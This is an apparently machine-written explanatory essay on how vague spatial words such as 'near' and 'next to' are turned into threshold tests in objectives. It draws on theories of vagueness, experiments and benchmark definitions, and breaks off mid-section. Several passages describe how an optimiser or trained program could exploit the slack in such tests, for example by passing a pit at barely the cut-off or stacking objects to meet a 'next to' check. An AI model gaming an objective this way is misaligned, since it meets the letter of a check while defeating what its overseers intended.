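# Vague Spatial and Relational Terms in Objectives, and How Agents Exploit Them

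## Vague spatial words and the objectives that use them

People tell each other where to go and what to avoid in words with no exact limits, such as "near", "beside", "far from" and "away from". This seldom causes trouble between people. A site manager can tell a driver, "Drive to the far side of the yard and keep away from the pit", and the driver sets off without asking for a distance. If the vehicle drives itself, a person or, more recently, a language model first has to replace those words with things the vehicle can measure.

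The replacement requires several decisions. "The far side" could mean the side far from the vehicle, the gate or the manager's office. If an engineer chooses the east fence, they must also decide how close to it counts as having arrived. The pit could be the hole alone or the hole and the soft ground around it, and the distance could be measured from the vehicle's wheels, its body or the tip of a raised bucket. Finally, the engineer chooses a number and writes that the vehicle's body must stay at least 2 metres from the edge of the hole.

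That rule is a threshold test, a yes-or-no check that compares a measured quantity with a fixed number. The vehicle's objective is the formal statement of what it is to achieve, including its constraints. It consists of the rule about the pit, a similar rule about arrival and a preference for short routes. An optimiser is a system that searches for the action that scores best on its objective. A route planner that compares thousands of paths and returns the shortest permitted one is an optimiser, and so is a program that learns by trial which behaviour earns the highest score.

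If the vehicle passes the pit at a distance of 2.1 metres, it passes the formal test, but a manager watching might well doubt that it has kept away from the pit. Slack means outcomes like this, which pass the formal test although the original word does not clearly apply to them. A cut-off of 5 metres would remove some of the slack, but it would also block routes that the manager would have accepted.

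A wrong-quantity error is a separate fault. The test measures something other than the relation the manager had in mind, so changing the cut-off can't fix it. Suppose the pit is a trench 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the engineer measures each vehicle's distance from the trench's centre. A vehicle 6 metres from the centre could be 5 metres clear of the long side, or it could be in the trench. If the engineer raises the cut-off to 11 metres, a vehicle 1 metre beyond the end of the trench passes, while a vehicle 9 metres clear of the long side fails.

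### Vagueness, ambiguity and underspecification

"Near" and "away from" are vague predicates, which are words or phrases with borderline cases and no evident sharp boundary. In a borderline case, the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, uses "vehicle" as one example. A car is plainly a vehicle, but people disagree about whether an elevator is one, and the same person may give different answers on different occasions.

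Égré describes "tall" as meaning "whose height exceeds t", with the value of t left open. "Near" can be read the same way, as "closer than t". A precise phrase such as "within 2 metres" fixes t and rules out any greater distance. By contrast, Égré notes that someone who learns that Safia is tall cannot rule out any particular height, but expects greater heights than before. So a vague instruction still carries information, and a driver who hears "keep away" learns something about where to steer.

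An ambiguous word, unlike a vague one, has several distinct meanings. "Pit" can mean a hole in the ground or the sunken bay where a mechanic works under a truck, and one question to the manager settles which is meant. Minock and Mollevik (2013), in *Context-dependent 'near' and 'far' in spatial databases via supervaluation*, distinguish vague words by their "inquiry resistance", meaning that no amount of further information decides a borderline case. They contrast this with a request for the buses that travel down D Street, which is unclear about whether to include buses that never stop there. Once the user answers that question, the request is exact. But if a restaurant is neither near nor far for someone in a given situation, measuring the distance more accurately does not often help.

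Égré instead counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the precise readings lie very close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. For an engineer, the classification matters less than a practical difference that fits both accounts. The manager can say which pit they meant, but any figure they give for how far "away" is could just as well have been a few centimetres higher or lower.

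Underspecification means that the speaker left something out. The manager gave no deadline or speed limit and did not say whether the bucket counts as part of the vehicle. Such omissions do not make a word vague. Égré gives the example of "two or four or six", which leaves the hearer uncertain about the number but has exact truth conditions. He calls this pragmatic vagueness and distinguishes it from the semantic vagueness of "many". Real instructions tend to mix all of these. Even after the engineer learns which pit, which part of the vehicle and what speed the manager meant, the engineer still does not know what "away" requires.

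### The sorites argument for "near"

The lack of a sharp edge leads to an old paradox, which tradition credits to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BCE. His version concerned a heap of grain, and the name "sorites" comes from the Greek for heap. Applied to the pit, it goes like this:

1. A vehicle 10 centimetres from the edge of the pit is near the pit.
2. If a vehicle at some distance is near the pit, then a vehicle one centimetre farther away is near it too.
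3. A vehicle one kilometre from the pit is not near it.

By the first statement, the vehicle is near the pit at 10 centimetres. By the second, it is therefore also near at 11, and so at 12. After 99,990 such steps, the vehicle is a kilometre away and still near the pit, which contradicts the third statement. Each statement looks true by itself, and the argument only repeats "if this, then that" reasoning.

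The second statement is the one most suspected. It expresses tolerance, the apparent principle that a very small change never affects whether a word applies. The statement is appealing because the step is too small for anyone to care about, and nobody would accept it with steps of 300 metres.

Minock and Mollevik, who take their terms from the researcher Kees van Deemter, pair tolerance with a principle they call admissibility, which says that if an object is near at one distance, it is also near at any shorter distance. Given admissibility, "near" can stop applying only once as the vehicle backs away. Anyone who rejects tolerance therefore has to hold that the vehicle stops being near at some exact point, perhaps between 3.41 and 3.42 metres. Philosophers disagree about whether such a point exists and whether anyone could know where it is.

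An engineer who writes a threshold test for a word like "near" has to pick an exact cut-off. The test respects tolerance everywhere except at that cut-off, where one centimetre turns failure into success. Minock and Mollevik also define "near" with thresholds, and they concede that their basic definition secures admissibility but does not directly address tolerance. Threshold tests require a yes or no answer, a demand the French mathematician Émile Borel objected to in 1907. Égré quotes him as saying that questions about whether "heap" applies were "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer".

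### How "near" differs from "tall"

The usual examples of vague words, such as "tall" and "heap", describe one thing, while "near" relates two. Much of the meaning of "near" depends on the second thing, the one we measure from.

Spatial words are most plainly vague about scale. In *IDEALI* (2022), a project on helping people locate connected devices, the researchers set "near" at 0.6 metres, between "very close" at 0.3 and "in the vicinity" at 1.2, and described the choice as arbitrary. Minock and Mollevik imagine a database that answers a request for nearby restaurants with two places within 300 metres. Both distances are reasonable, although the second is 500 times the first.

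The boundary of "near" also depends on purpose. Somebody with twenty minutes for lunch wants a closer restaurant than somebody with an hour, and rain shortens the acceptable walk. Minock and Mollevik, standing at the Capitol in Washington, would call the White House near for an afternoon's outing but not for a five-minute walk. They suspect that any vague word is true in some context and false in another; even Tokyo is near to an intergalactic traveller. Instead of describing contexts in full, their system gives each one a name ("a 5-minute walk") and learns from examples what "near" covers under that name. This is sensible, but somebody must recognise which context applies before the learned boundary is useful.

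Their basic definition uses straight-line distance "for now", which ignores obstacles. For the vehicle in the yard, that may be the wrong thing to measure. A vehicle three metres from the pit but behind a concrete wall is safer than one six metres away on a muddy slope. If the manager was worried that the vehicle might slide in, testing straight-line distance is a wrong-quantity error, however generous the cut-off.

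Objects other than the vehicle and the pit can also affect whether "near" applies. In *Context affects scale selection for proximity terms*, Burigo and Coventry ran three experiments in which people rated how well "near" and "far" described a scene. Each scene contained a reference object, the object whose position was being described, and a third object at the same distance from the reference object. The ratings changed when the experimenters varied only the distance between the described object and the third object. A formula that uses only the distance between vehicle and pit cannot reproduce that effect.

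Nearness also need not be symmetric. A speaker who says that a kiosk is near the cathedral may balk at saying that the cathedral is near the kiosk. Özçep, Grütter and Möller (2012), in *Nearness Rules and Scaled Proximity*, analysed a formal definition that behaves like this. In simplified form, where districts are grouped into counties, district A is near district B if A lies in, or touches, the county that contains B. Suppose A is outside B's county but touches it, while B does not touch A's county. Then A is near B but B is not near A, because the second place sets the scale. The definition is not transitive either, so A can be near B and B near C without A being near C. This shows that a consistent rule for nearness can be asymmetric, though it is not evidence about how people talk.

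The choice of preposition is also an unreliable guide to distance. In *What Do You Mean You're in Trafalgar Square?*, Aflaki, Stock and colleagues (2022) collected descriptions from Google searches for nine prepositions at three London sites and worked out the distances at which writers accept each one. Writers used "next to" and "adjacent to" across a wide range of distances, and "beside" across a narrower one. They also used "in", "at" and "on" for things that were only close by. An engineer who codes "adjacent to" as "touching" is using a logical definition that doesn't match how people use the phrase. Vasardani, Stirling and Winter make a similar but broader criticism of the formal models in geographic information science, whose definitions cover only some of the ways speakers use prepositions.

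### Measuring how people use "near"

If the boundary depends on so much, one could ask people where it lies. In *Nearness relations in environmental space*, Worboys (2001) ran an experiment of this kind on "near" and compared three ways of analysing the subjects' judgments. Environmental space is space at the scale of a neighbourhood or a campus, too large to take in from one spot.

Worboys analyses nearness in three ways. The first draws a neighbourhood around each place, with a broad boundary for the places that are neither clearly near nor clearly not near. The second treats nearness as a matter of degree, related to measures of distance. The third uses a four-valued logic, in which "x is near y" may be true, false, neither or both. Worboys uses the extra values to consider two rival hypotheses about the psychology of vague words. The truth-gap hypothesis is that people faced with a borderline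 case think neither "near" nor "not near" is right, while the truth-glut hypothesis is that they think both are. Duckham and Worboys later applied a three-valued version of the relation to experimental data, and looked for sets of landmarks from which one could partly infer which other places are near each other.

An engineer may code "keep away from" the pit as the negation of "near", so the vehicle succeeds whenever it is not near the pit. If the gap hypothesis is right, and speakers recognise a middle band where neither "near" nor "away from" fits, this coding counts the whole band as success, and all of it becomes slack. Minock and Mollevik avoid the problem by giving "far" its own threshold, above the one for "near", and leaving the distances between them undecided.

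A small study by Robinson and Wong, *Acquiring Approximate Representations of Some Spatial Relations*, is more useful for figures on how much people differ. A computer questioned five people about settlements on two maps, one with 29 settlements around Waycross, Georgia, and one with 112 around Hartford, Connecticut. Each session dealt with one term, such as "near", "close to" or "far", and each person did sixteen sessions, usually at least a day apart. People could consult the map but could answer only yes or no to questions such as "Is Port Ewen close to Waterbury?" After each answer, the program revised its estimate of what the person meant by the term, then chose the next settlement to give as much information as possible about where that person's boundary lay.

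No more than three of the five people agreed on any term. With the Georgia map, all five gave different definitions of "far", "distant from" and "short distance from". With the Connecticut map, there was no agreement on "close to", "remote from" or "in the vicinity of". The larger map did not noticeably increase the variation. Forty sessions produced 17 distinct patterns of questions and answers on the smaller map and 18 on the larger.

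Robinson and Wong had only five participants, and they counted two people as agreeing only if their whole sequence of answers matched. Two people who differed on a single doubtful town therefore counted as disagreeing, so the result is compatible with wide agreement about the clear cases. The *IDEALI* trial, which had ten participants, also suggests such agreement. All ten called a pair of glasses "very close" to a lamp, and in another scene nine in ten answers put a remote control "very close" to a wheelchair.

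So the engineer who writes "2 metres" has probably picked one of several figures that sensible people might choose. This would hardly matter with a human driver, since most drivers give a pit more room than the rules require. But an optimiser compares the routes that pass the test by score alone, so it may choose one that barely passes, even if the manager would consider it too close to the pit.

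## What theories of vagueness say about where the line falls

An engineer who sets the cut-off for "far from the pit" at 2 metres might wonder whether the phrase already has a boundary somewhere else, which would make that figure wrong. We can compare different philosophers' views on this by considering what they would say about the sentence "A vehicle 3 metres from the pit is far from it."

In the sorites argument for "far", a vehicle starts far from the pit and moves towards it one centimetre at a time. If one centimetre never makes the difference between far and not far, the vehicle still counts as far when it is 10 centimetres from the edge. Most philosophers think the mistake is in this assumption, called the tolerance premise, though they disagree about what is wrong with it. Others responded more drastically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*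 (1997), Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held that logic does not apply to vague words at all, and Unger and Wheeler concluded that words such as "heap" apply to nothing.

### Epistemicism

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is our ignorance of where they lie. On this view, the sentence about 3 metres is already either true or false, and the tolerance premise is false because an approaching vehicle stops being far at one particular centimetre. The Stoic Chrysippus held a view of this kind in the third century BCE, and its best-known modern defender is Timothy Williamson.

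Williamson explains this ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose a vehicle at 2.87 metres is far and a vehicle at 2.86 metres is not. A manager who looks at the vehicle at 2.87 metres and calls it far is right, but only by luck, because they would have said the same at 2.86 metres and been wrong. They therefore don't know that it is far. In general, someone can know that a vehicle is far only if a slightly closer vehicle would be far too. The closest far position does not meet this condition, so nobody can identify it. A tape measure would not help, because the manager would still not know exactly where "far" begins.

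The obvious objection is that nobody set the line at 2.87 metres. Williamson answers that the way speakers use a word determines its meaning, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this adds another mystery, because we could test a proposed rule for deriving boundaries from usage only by checking whether it gave the right boundaries, and we don't know those.

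Critics also point out that, with a borderline vehicle, speakers are as reluctant to say "far" as "not far". If usage is evenly balanced, it is hard to see what makes one of the two correct. Williamson replies that truth and falsity are not symmetrical. He holds that a sentence is false whenever it fails to be true, so an even balance makes "far" false. He adds that no rival theorist can calculate meanings from usage either, which seems fair. The tie-breaking rule is less convincing, because it leaves open how much imbalance would make "far" true.

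### Supervaluationism

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes vagueness as "deficiency of meaning". Speakers have settled that a kilometre is far from the pit and that 10 centimetres is not, but have left many cases in between open. Someone could give "far" a sharp boundary in various ways without contradicting what is already settled, and each of these ways is a precisification. On Fine's account, a sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

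Suppose "far" had only three precisifications, with cut-offs at 2, 3.5 and 5 metres. A vehicle 10 metres away is far on all three, so the sentence "The vehicle is far" is true. A vehicle 3 metres away is far on the 2-metre cut-off but not on the other two, so the sentence is neither true nor false.

The tolerance premise, however, is false, because it fails somewhere on every precisification. With a cut-off of 2 metres it fails between 2 and 1.99 metres, and with a cut-off of 3.5 metres, between 3.5 and 3.49. So "there is a centimetre at which the vehicle stops being far" is true. But no statement that names a particular centimetre is true, because for each candidate the boundary lies elsewhere on some precisification.

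This looks like the sharp boundary that supervaluationists meant to deny. Ordinarily, if it is true that somebody in the room took the keys, it is true of a particular person that they took them. Supervaluationists answer that a sharp boundary would require a particular distance at which it is true that "far" stops applying, and they deny that there is one. Fine compares this to ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whichever kind of bank the speaker means, although neither half is true on both readings.

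Fine admits that some of this is counter-intuitive. He accepts it because his account preserves what he calls penumbral connections, which are logical relations between borderline sentences. If one vehicle is 3 metres from the pit and another is 3.2 metres away, neither is clearly far, but "if the closer one is far, so is the other" is plainly true wherever one draws the line. Rosanna Keefe defends the theory more pragmatically, arguing that its oddities are acceptable because it does best overall.

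### Degree theories

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). Suppose that "It is far" is true to degree 0 for distances up to 2 metres, and that the degree rises steadily to 1 at 5 metres. At 3 metres, the sentence is then true to degree one third.

A common version uses a rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. If A and B stand for the grades of two sentences, the grade of "if the first, then the second" is

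min(1, 1 − A + B).

So a conditional falls short of full truth by however much its second half is less true than its first. Each centimetre between 5 and 2 metres lowers the grade of "far" by 1/300, so the conditional "if a vehicle at 3 metres is far, so is a vehicle at 2.99" has grade 299/300. This explains why the tolerance premise is so appealing. It is very nearly true, but the small losses add up, and over 300 steps the grade of "far" falls from 1 to 0.

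If an argument needs wholly true premises, the sorites fails because its tolerance premise is not wholly true. Machina instead proposed that an argument is valid only if its conclusion is at least as true as its least true premise. By that standard the sorites is invalid, because its premises are nearly true but its conclusion has grade 0.

Exact grades are hard to justify. It is unclear, for example, why 3 metres should get one third rather than 0.34. An engineer who could not defend one exact boundary now needs an exact grade for every distance. Some defenders reply that the numbers are features of the model. Hyde uses infinitely many values as a formal device without claiming that truth has degrees. Nicholas Smith, who does believe in degrees of truth, allows a vague word many acceptable interpretations, so no single assignment has to be correct. These replies seem sensible, but they mean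 that an engineer can't use the theory to justify choosing one third.

A single scale also works only if any two cases are comparable. Égré notes that many vague words involve several qualities and leave open how to weigh them. If "far" has to reflect safety, it may be unclear whether 2.5 metres away on firm ground counts as farther than 3.5 metres away on mud.

Degree theories also face a logical difficulty. In the usual versions, an "and" sentence takes the lower of its parts' grades. If two vehicles are each 3.5 metres from the pit, where "far" has grade one half, then "the left vehicle is far and the right one is not" comes out half true, although the distances are identical. Dorr (2005), in *Vagueness and many-valued logic*, makes the same point with two towers of equal height. Dorothy Edgington's version avoids this result because the parts' grades alone do not determine the grade of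 the whole sentence, and it keeps classical logic.

### Contextualism

Almost everyone accepts that the boundary of "far" depends on the purpose. Contextualists add that the boundary can also move during a sorites argument, because attending to a case changes the context. The sentence about 3 metres could then be true at one point in a conversation and false a minute later, even if the vehicle hasn't moved.

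Diana Raffman's 1994 version describes a speaker who goes through the series step by step. Suppose the manager watches a vehicle creep towards the pit and must say at every centimetre whether it is still far. At 2.7 metres, perhaps, they switch to "not far". Raffman hypothesises that they then also become disposed to say "not far" of several positions they have just called far. They therefore treat neighbouring positions alike at any given moment, even though their verdict has changed. On this view the tolerance premise is false, and we accept it because we confuse it with the true claim that two neighbouring positions get the same verdict when we consider them as a pair.

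Delia Graff Fara combined epistemicism with the idea that the boundary moves. Telling nearly identical cases apart takes effort, so a speaker who compares two of them treats them as the same for present purposes. The boundary is sharp, but it never falls between the two cases the speaker is considering.

Jason Stanley objected with a sorites that seems to hold the context fixed. Adapted to the pit, it runs, "If that position is far then that one is too, and if that one is, then that one is", and so on. "Far" occurs only once. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", "now" must refer to the same time for both people. If "far" works like "now", its boundary can't move from one clause to the next, yet the argument is as tempting as before.

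Raffman replied that vague words do not work like "now". "That elephant is big, and so is that flea" uses "big" once, with a different standard for each animal. This answers Stanley's argument, but critics also object that she has explained why a person going through the series is fooled, while the paradox is about the distances themselves, whether or not anyone is looking at them.

Raffman's 2014 theory does not depend on shifts. She argues that however finely we specify the context, a competent speaker may stop applying a vague word at any of several places, and the choice among them is arbitrary. For example, a speaker describing ballerinas in 2024 may stop calling them "old" at 33, 32 or 31.5. Every permissible way of using the word has a last case, so the tolerance premise is false on each.

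### How people describe borderline cases

Many speakers seem less sure than Fine, who thought it obvious that a borderline thing cannot be both red and not red. In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square, ranging from touching to as far apart as the screen allowed. Each student rated a single sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). One group rated "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", another rated the shortened form "both is and isn't near the square", and two more rated "neither" versions.

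Seventy-six students gave ratings that rose to a peak and then fell. The highest average for any pair was only 4.1, partly because students' ratings peaked at different pairs. Students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7. Only 14 students answered 1 throughout, which is how someone who thinks that no contradiction is even slightly true would be expected to answer.

These figures cause some trouble for every account above. In the usual degree theories, a contradiction is at most half true, which suggests ratings of no more than about 4. A contextualist can say that the boundary of "near" shifted partway through the sentence, but students agreed just as much with the shortened form, where "near" occurs once. That counts against treating "near" like "now", though Ripley thinks other forms of contextualism survive. Epistemicists and supervaluationists would most naturally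 say the students were mistaken, but Ripley found no existing account of the mistake that predicts a peak in the middle. He defends the view that such contradictions are true, and concedes that he must then explain why agreement was not higher.

Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up. The man of 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm) was the borderline case, and these were the answers about him:

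| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More than half of those who accepted "neither" also accepted "tall and not tall". The answers therefore do not clearly favour either hypothesis that Worboys considered for "near": that people find both descriptions wrong, or that they find both right.

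Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that hearers interpret vague words in two ways. They normally take "tall" strictly, to mean tall on every precisification, so they may reject both "tall" and "not tall" for a man of borderline height. Taken strictly, "tall and not tall" could describe nobody, so hearers interpret the phrase more loosely, as "tall on some precisifications and not on others", which is what supervaluationists mean by borderline.

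Bonini and colleagues asked 652 students at Italian universities for the exact figures at which vague terms become true or false, including "far apart", said of two cities. For "tall", in one trial, the lowest height that made the word true averaged 178.30 cm, and the greatest height that made it false averaged 167.22 cm. Bonini and colleagues attributed the 11 cm gap to ignorance. On their account, people assume that there is a line but hold back when they are unsure which side a case is on. Alxatib and Pelletier object that people in their own study should have chosen "can't tell" more often if they felt ignorant. This is some evidence against the explanation, though a student might also avoid that answer because it feels like giving up.

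None of this shows whether "far" has a hidden boundary, since people can be wrong about their own words. But if an engineer asks the manager whether 3 metres is far, the manager may well answer "yes and no". The engineer should take that as a sign that 3 metres is a borderline case, not that the manager is careless.

### The borderline zone has no sharp edge either

The engineer might replace the single line with a borderline zone from 1 to 3 metres. Anything closer is not far, and anything beyond is clearly far. This creates two sharp edges instead of one. A vehicle at 2.99 metres is borderline and one at 3.01 metres is clearly far, but nothing in how people use "far" supports that distinction. The earlier example's range of cut-offs, from 2 to 5 metres, had equally arbitrary edges.

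The word "borderline" has borderline cases of its own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of twilight, which lies between day and night but has no clear beginning. Dorr points out that we can turn a sorites argument about "heap" into one about "true" by replacing each claim that some grains make a heap with the claim that it is true that they make a heap.

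Supervaluationists can respond by making "admissible" vague as well. Suppose 5 metres is an admissible cut-off for "far", 8 metres is not, and 6 metres is a doubtful case. A vehicle at 5.9 metres is then borderline if the 6-metre cut-off is admissible and clearly far if it isn't, so whether the vehicle is borderline is unsettled. But the boundary of "doubtful" raises the same problem. Fine's formal treatment uses sets of precisifications, then sets of those sets, and so on without end.

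A smooth curve may not avoid the problem of where the borderline zone begins. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) used judgments of 482 items in 17 categories to compare how typical an item was with how many people placed it in the category. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well, with no break at which a borderline zone could begin. But the curve shows how many people said an item belonged, which may differ from how true it is that the item belongs. Fine had also objected that a continuous scale of truth cannot express that somebody is a clear borderline case.

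Epistemicists are perhaps in the easiest position, because on their view a borderline case is one we cannot decide, and the limits of what we can decide may also be sharp and unknown.

Some philosophers doubt that the levels of borderline cases go on forever. Raffman notes that people do not talk about borderline borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the defenders' reply that people also avoid repeating "million", even though the repetition is meaningful and only confusing. An engineer does not need to settle this dispute, because the first step is enough to show that someone has to decide where the edges of the borderline zone fall.

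### What this means for choosing a number

All four accounts apply only after someone has decided what to measure. Dean and Sanders (2025) point out in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics* that we cannot state a tolerance premise such as "one centimetre makes no difference" until we have chosen a unit and a way of measuring. A theory of vagueness therefore does not protect against a wrong-quantity error.

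For an epistemicist, the engineer's number is an estimate of a boundary that already exists. Evidence about how people use "far" can improve the estimate but never confirm it to the centimetre. Williamson's principle is also a reason to add a margin beyond the cut-off, because we can know that a vehicle is far only if a slightly closer one would be far too. Égré thinks that vagueness involves both ignorance and open meaning, and describes a judgment such as "Safia is tall" with joint probabilities for her height and the threshold. An engineer could do the same for the vehicle's distance and the cut-off for "far".

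A supervaluationist would tell the engineer to choose a distance that satisfies every candidate cut-off. If the candidates were 2, 3.5 and 5 metres, the engineer would require 5, and every vehicle that passed would be far from the pit under all three. The drawback is that the rule would also forbid a route 4 metres from the pit, which is not clearly too close. For an instruction to park near the gate, the engineer would instead use the smallest candidate.

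A degree theorist would have the engineer grade the distances, so that 4 metres counts as better than 3 without either being simply right or wrong. But a vehicle either takes a path or it doesn't. If the engineer requires a grade of at least 0.8, that is still a cut-off, only on a different scale. Égré describes the same problem with programs that sort cases into two classes. The programs produce a probability, and someone must still choose the threshold that turns it into a yes or no, partly by considering what is useful.

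A contextualist would have the engineer fix the number for the occasion, such as this vehicle in this yard on a dry afternoon. Recording those conditions next to the number would help keep anyone from reusing it on a wet day. On Raffman's later theory, several numbers are acceptable even for that one occasion, so one engineer could write 3 metres and another 3.2 without either making a mistake.

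## How a vague spatial word becomes a numerical test

Suppose the engineer in the yard settles on 3 metres for "far from the pit". The vehicle can't use that figure until the engineer also decides what to measure, as discussed earlier, and whether half a second at 2.9 metres counts as a failure. These decisions can matter more than the metre or two people might dispute in the cut-off. On a vehicle 6 metres long, measuring from the centre instead of the front bumper moves the boundary by 3 metres.

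### Which points, which measure and for how long

*Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (Chouai, Okumus and Kugele, 2026) gives explicit rules for 83 properties and relations in traffic scenes, such as "near", "behind" and "follows", so that software can check a language model's statements about a scene. Some rules use a vehicle's centre, and others use its footprint, the rectangle it covers on the road. A car is "in" a crosswalk when its centre is inside it, but "intersects" the crosswalk as soon as any part of its footprint is. An engineer who coded "stay out of the crosswalk" with the centre rule would let a car stop with almost half its length over the stripes.

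Chouai and colleagues count two vehicles as "near" each other if the gap between their footprints is over 2 metres and no more than 5. Two 12-metre buses standing in line with 3 metres between them are therefore near, although their centres are 15 metres apart.

The same framework also sets a minimum safe following distance that depends on speed. The rule, which comes from a United Nations regulation, is to multiply the car's speed by a time gap. This gap rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, so the distance rises from 2 metres to about 27. A distance of 5 metres is ample in a crawling queue but dangerous at 60 km/h, even though the cars are equally "near" in both cases. If someone who says "don't get too near the car in front" is worried about braking, using a fixed distance is a wrong-quantity error.

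Whoever writes the test also chooses how long the conditions must hold. One car "follows" another only if they have held for at least a second, which excludes a car that briefly lines up behind another. "Near" has no minimum duration, so it can start or stop applying from one frame to the next.

### Published cut-offs for "near" and "next to"

Researchers in other fields have written similar definitions. *SpatialMem* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs rooms in three dimensions from ordinary video, then answers questions about where things are. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tests whether a cheap robot arm can carry out instructions such as "Place the flower pot next to the bottle opener".

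| Source | Word | What the distance lies between | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | next to | outlines of two objects, seen from above | up to 2 inches (5 cm) |
| Zheng and colleagues | attached | an object's box and the plane of a wall, door or window | under 0.6 m |
| Zheng and colleagues | near | an object's box and the box of a wall, door or window | under 1.2 m |
| Chouai and colleagues | very near | footprints of two road users | over 0 and up to 2 m |
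| Chouai and colleagues | near | footprints of two road users | over 2 and up to 5 m |

The numbers differ partly because streets are larger than tables, but scale does not explain all of the difference. For household objects, Zheng and colleagues set a limit of 1.2 metres for "near", while *IDEALI* uses the same limit for "in the vicinity". Zheng and colleagues say they chose their thresholds empirically and applied them unchanged to every scene.

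Under the driving definition, a pedestrian 1.5 metres from a car is "very near" it and therefore not "near" it, because Chouai and colleagues made the labels mutually exclusive. This violates the earlier admissibility principle that anything closer than a near thing is also near. The violation is harmless when the goal is to give each pair of road users a single label. But if an engineer used this "near" in an objective such as "do not be near pedestrians", a car 3 metres from a pedestrian could comply by moving close enough to be "very near" instead.

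It is also unclear whether drivers would agree with the 5-metre limit. Chouai and colleagues compared some of their rules with human labels in 200 scenarios from each of two driving datasets. The average F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases into a figure between 0 and 1, were 0.94 and 0.93. But those scores cover relations such as following, overtaking and yielding. The researchers relied on consistency checks and visual inspection for spatial relations.

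In *SpatialMem*, Zheng and colleagues represent each object by a box aligned with the room model's axes, and the shape of this box affects the distance. A narrow bench set diagonally across a corner gets a box much larger than itself, and the empty part of that box may be "near" a window even when the bench is not. Their formula for "attached" measures the distance to a wall's plane. If the software does not limit the plane to the wall's extent, a lamp several metres beyond the end of a wall but in line with it counts as attached.

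The system must also estimate the size of the room. Ordinary video does not show absolute scale, so Zheng and colleagues assume that every ceiling is 2.5 metres high. In a room with a 3-metre ceiling, the calculated distances are a sixth too short, so the 1.2-metre limit corresponds to a real distance of 1.44 metres.

Zheng and colleagues excluded every case within 0.15 metres of a cut-off from their test questions as ambiguous. For "near", this removed distances between 1.05 and 1.35 metres. This is a reasonable way to score a system, because it shouldn't lose marks on cases that careful people might judge either way. People who audited a sample of the questions accepted 98.6% of the answers they could check, but that figure measures agreement only after the hardest cases were removed. A system in use still has to handle those cases, such as a chair 1.25 metres from a window.

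The 0.15-metre band is also narrow compared with the reconstruction errors. After Zheng and colleagues aligned their room models with the official ones, the median position error was 0.44 metres. Some cases outside the band may therefore still fall on the wrong side of the cut-off.

### What the extra conditions for "next to" exclude

In Hickok's first test, the robot succeeds if the outline of the object it moves ends within 2 inches of the outline of the named neighbour, both seen from directly above. Measuring between outlines makes the test work for objects of any size. Two 10-inch dinner plates placed an inch apart have centres 11 inches apart, so they would fail a 2-inch limit between centres, which the robot could meet only by stacking them.

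If the measurement were the only test, many results would pass that nobody would describe as placing one object next to another. Hickok adds several conditions, mostly without giving reasons, but it is fairly easy to work out what each one prevents.

The object must move at least an inch. Without this condition, a robot could succeed by doing nothing whenever the object started within 2 inches of its neighbour.

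No other object may move more than an inch. Without this limit, the robot could push the bottle opener over to the flower pot, or sweep everything on the table into a heap. Hickok states part of the purpose here, since the task description includes not disturbing other objects.

The robot must not be touching the object at the end, and the software counts any force above 0.05 newtons as touching. This rule is needed because the test measures only horizontal position, so a flower pot held 20 centimetres above the table can have exactly the right outline.

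Success must last for 5 seconds without a break, which excludes a ball that rolls past the right spot or a bottle that stands there briefly before falling over. A failure must also last 5 seconds before it ends the attempt, which Hickok says is to let the robot undo a brief mistake.

The object also may not stay in contact with another object for more than 5 seconds. A mug standing on a book passes the 2-inch test because their outlines overlap when seen from above, making the distance between them zero. In 45 trials on a real robot arm, an agent that combined a language model with a learned grasping program failed 16 times. In 6 of those failures, the placement did not meet the criteria, and Hickok gives setting the object on top of its neighbour as an example.

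Hickok uses the contact rule to exclude stacking, but the rule also excludes books that stand side by side and touch, even though these are among the clearest cases of "next to" in ordinary English. A rule about height would have separated the two arrangements, but it would have required one more measurement and one more tolerance.

The test still allows the robot to nudge the neighbour nine tenths of an inch towards the object, and allows a pen to lie in the gap between them. For "between", Hickok requires the object's centre to lie within 1.75 inches of the line joining the centres of its two neighbours, and to be closer to each neighbour than they are to each other. An object can pass this test while almost touching one neighbour and standing far from the other, but the task description says it should end "centred" between them, which could mean halfway along the line or merely on it.

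The learned control programs in this benchmark imitated 3,629 demonstrations by human operators and did not train on the score. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how much of this slack a program trained on the score would use. Programs trained on comparable scores have found such gaps, as a later section describes.

### "Well clear" before it had a number

Under US flight rules, a pilot who must give way to another aircraft "may not pass over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear". *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations*, by Hardy, Jack and Hoffler, describes this as a qualitative standard that depends on the pilot's ability, judgment and preferences. In *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation* (2011), Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes suspect that the rule was made subjective on purpose, to leave room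 for that judgment.

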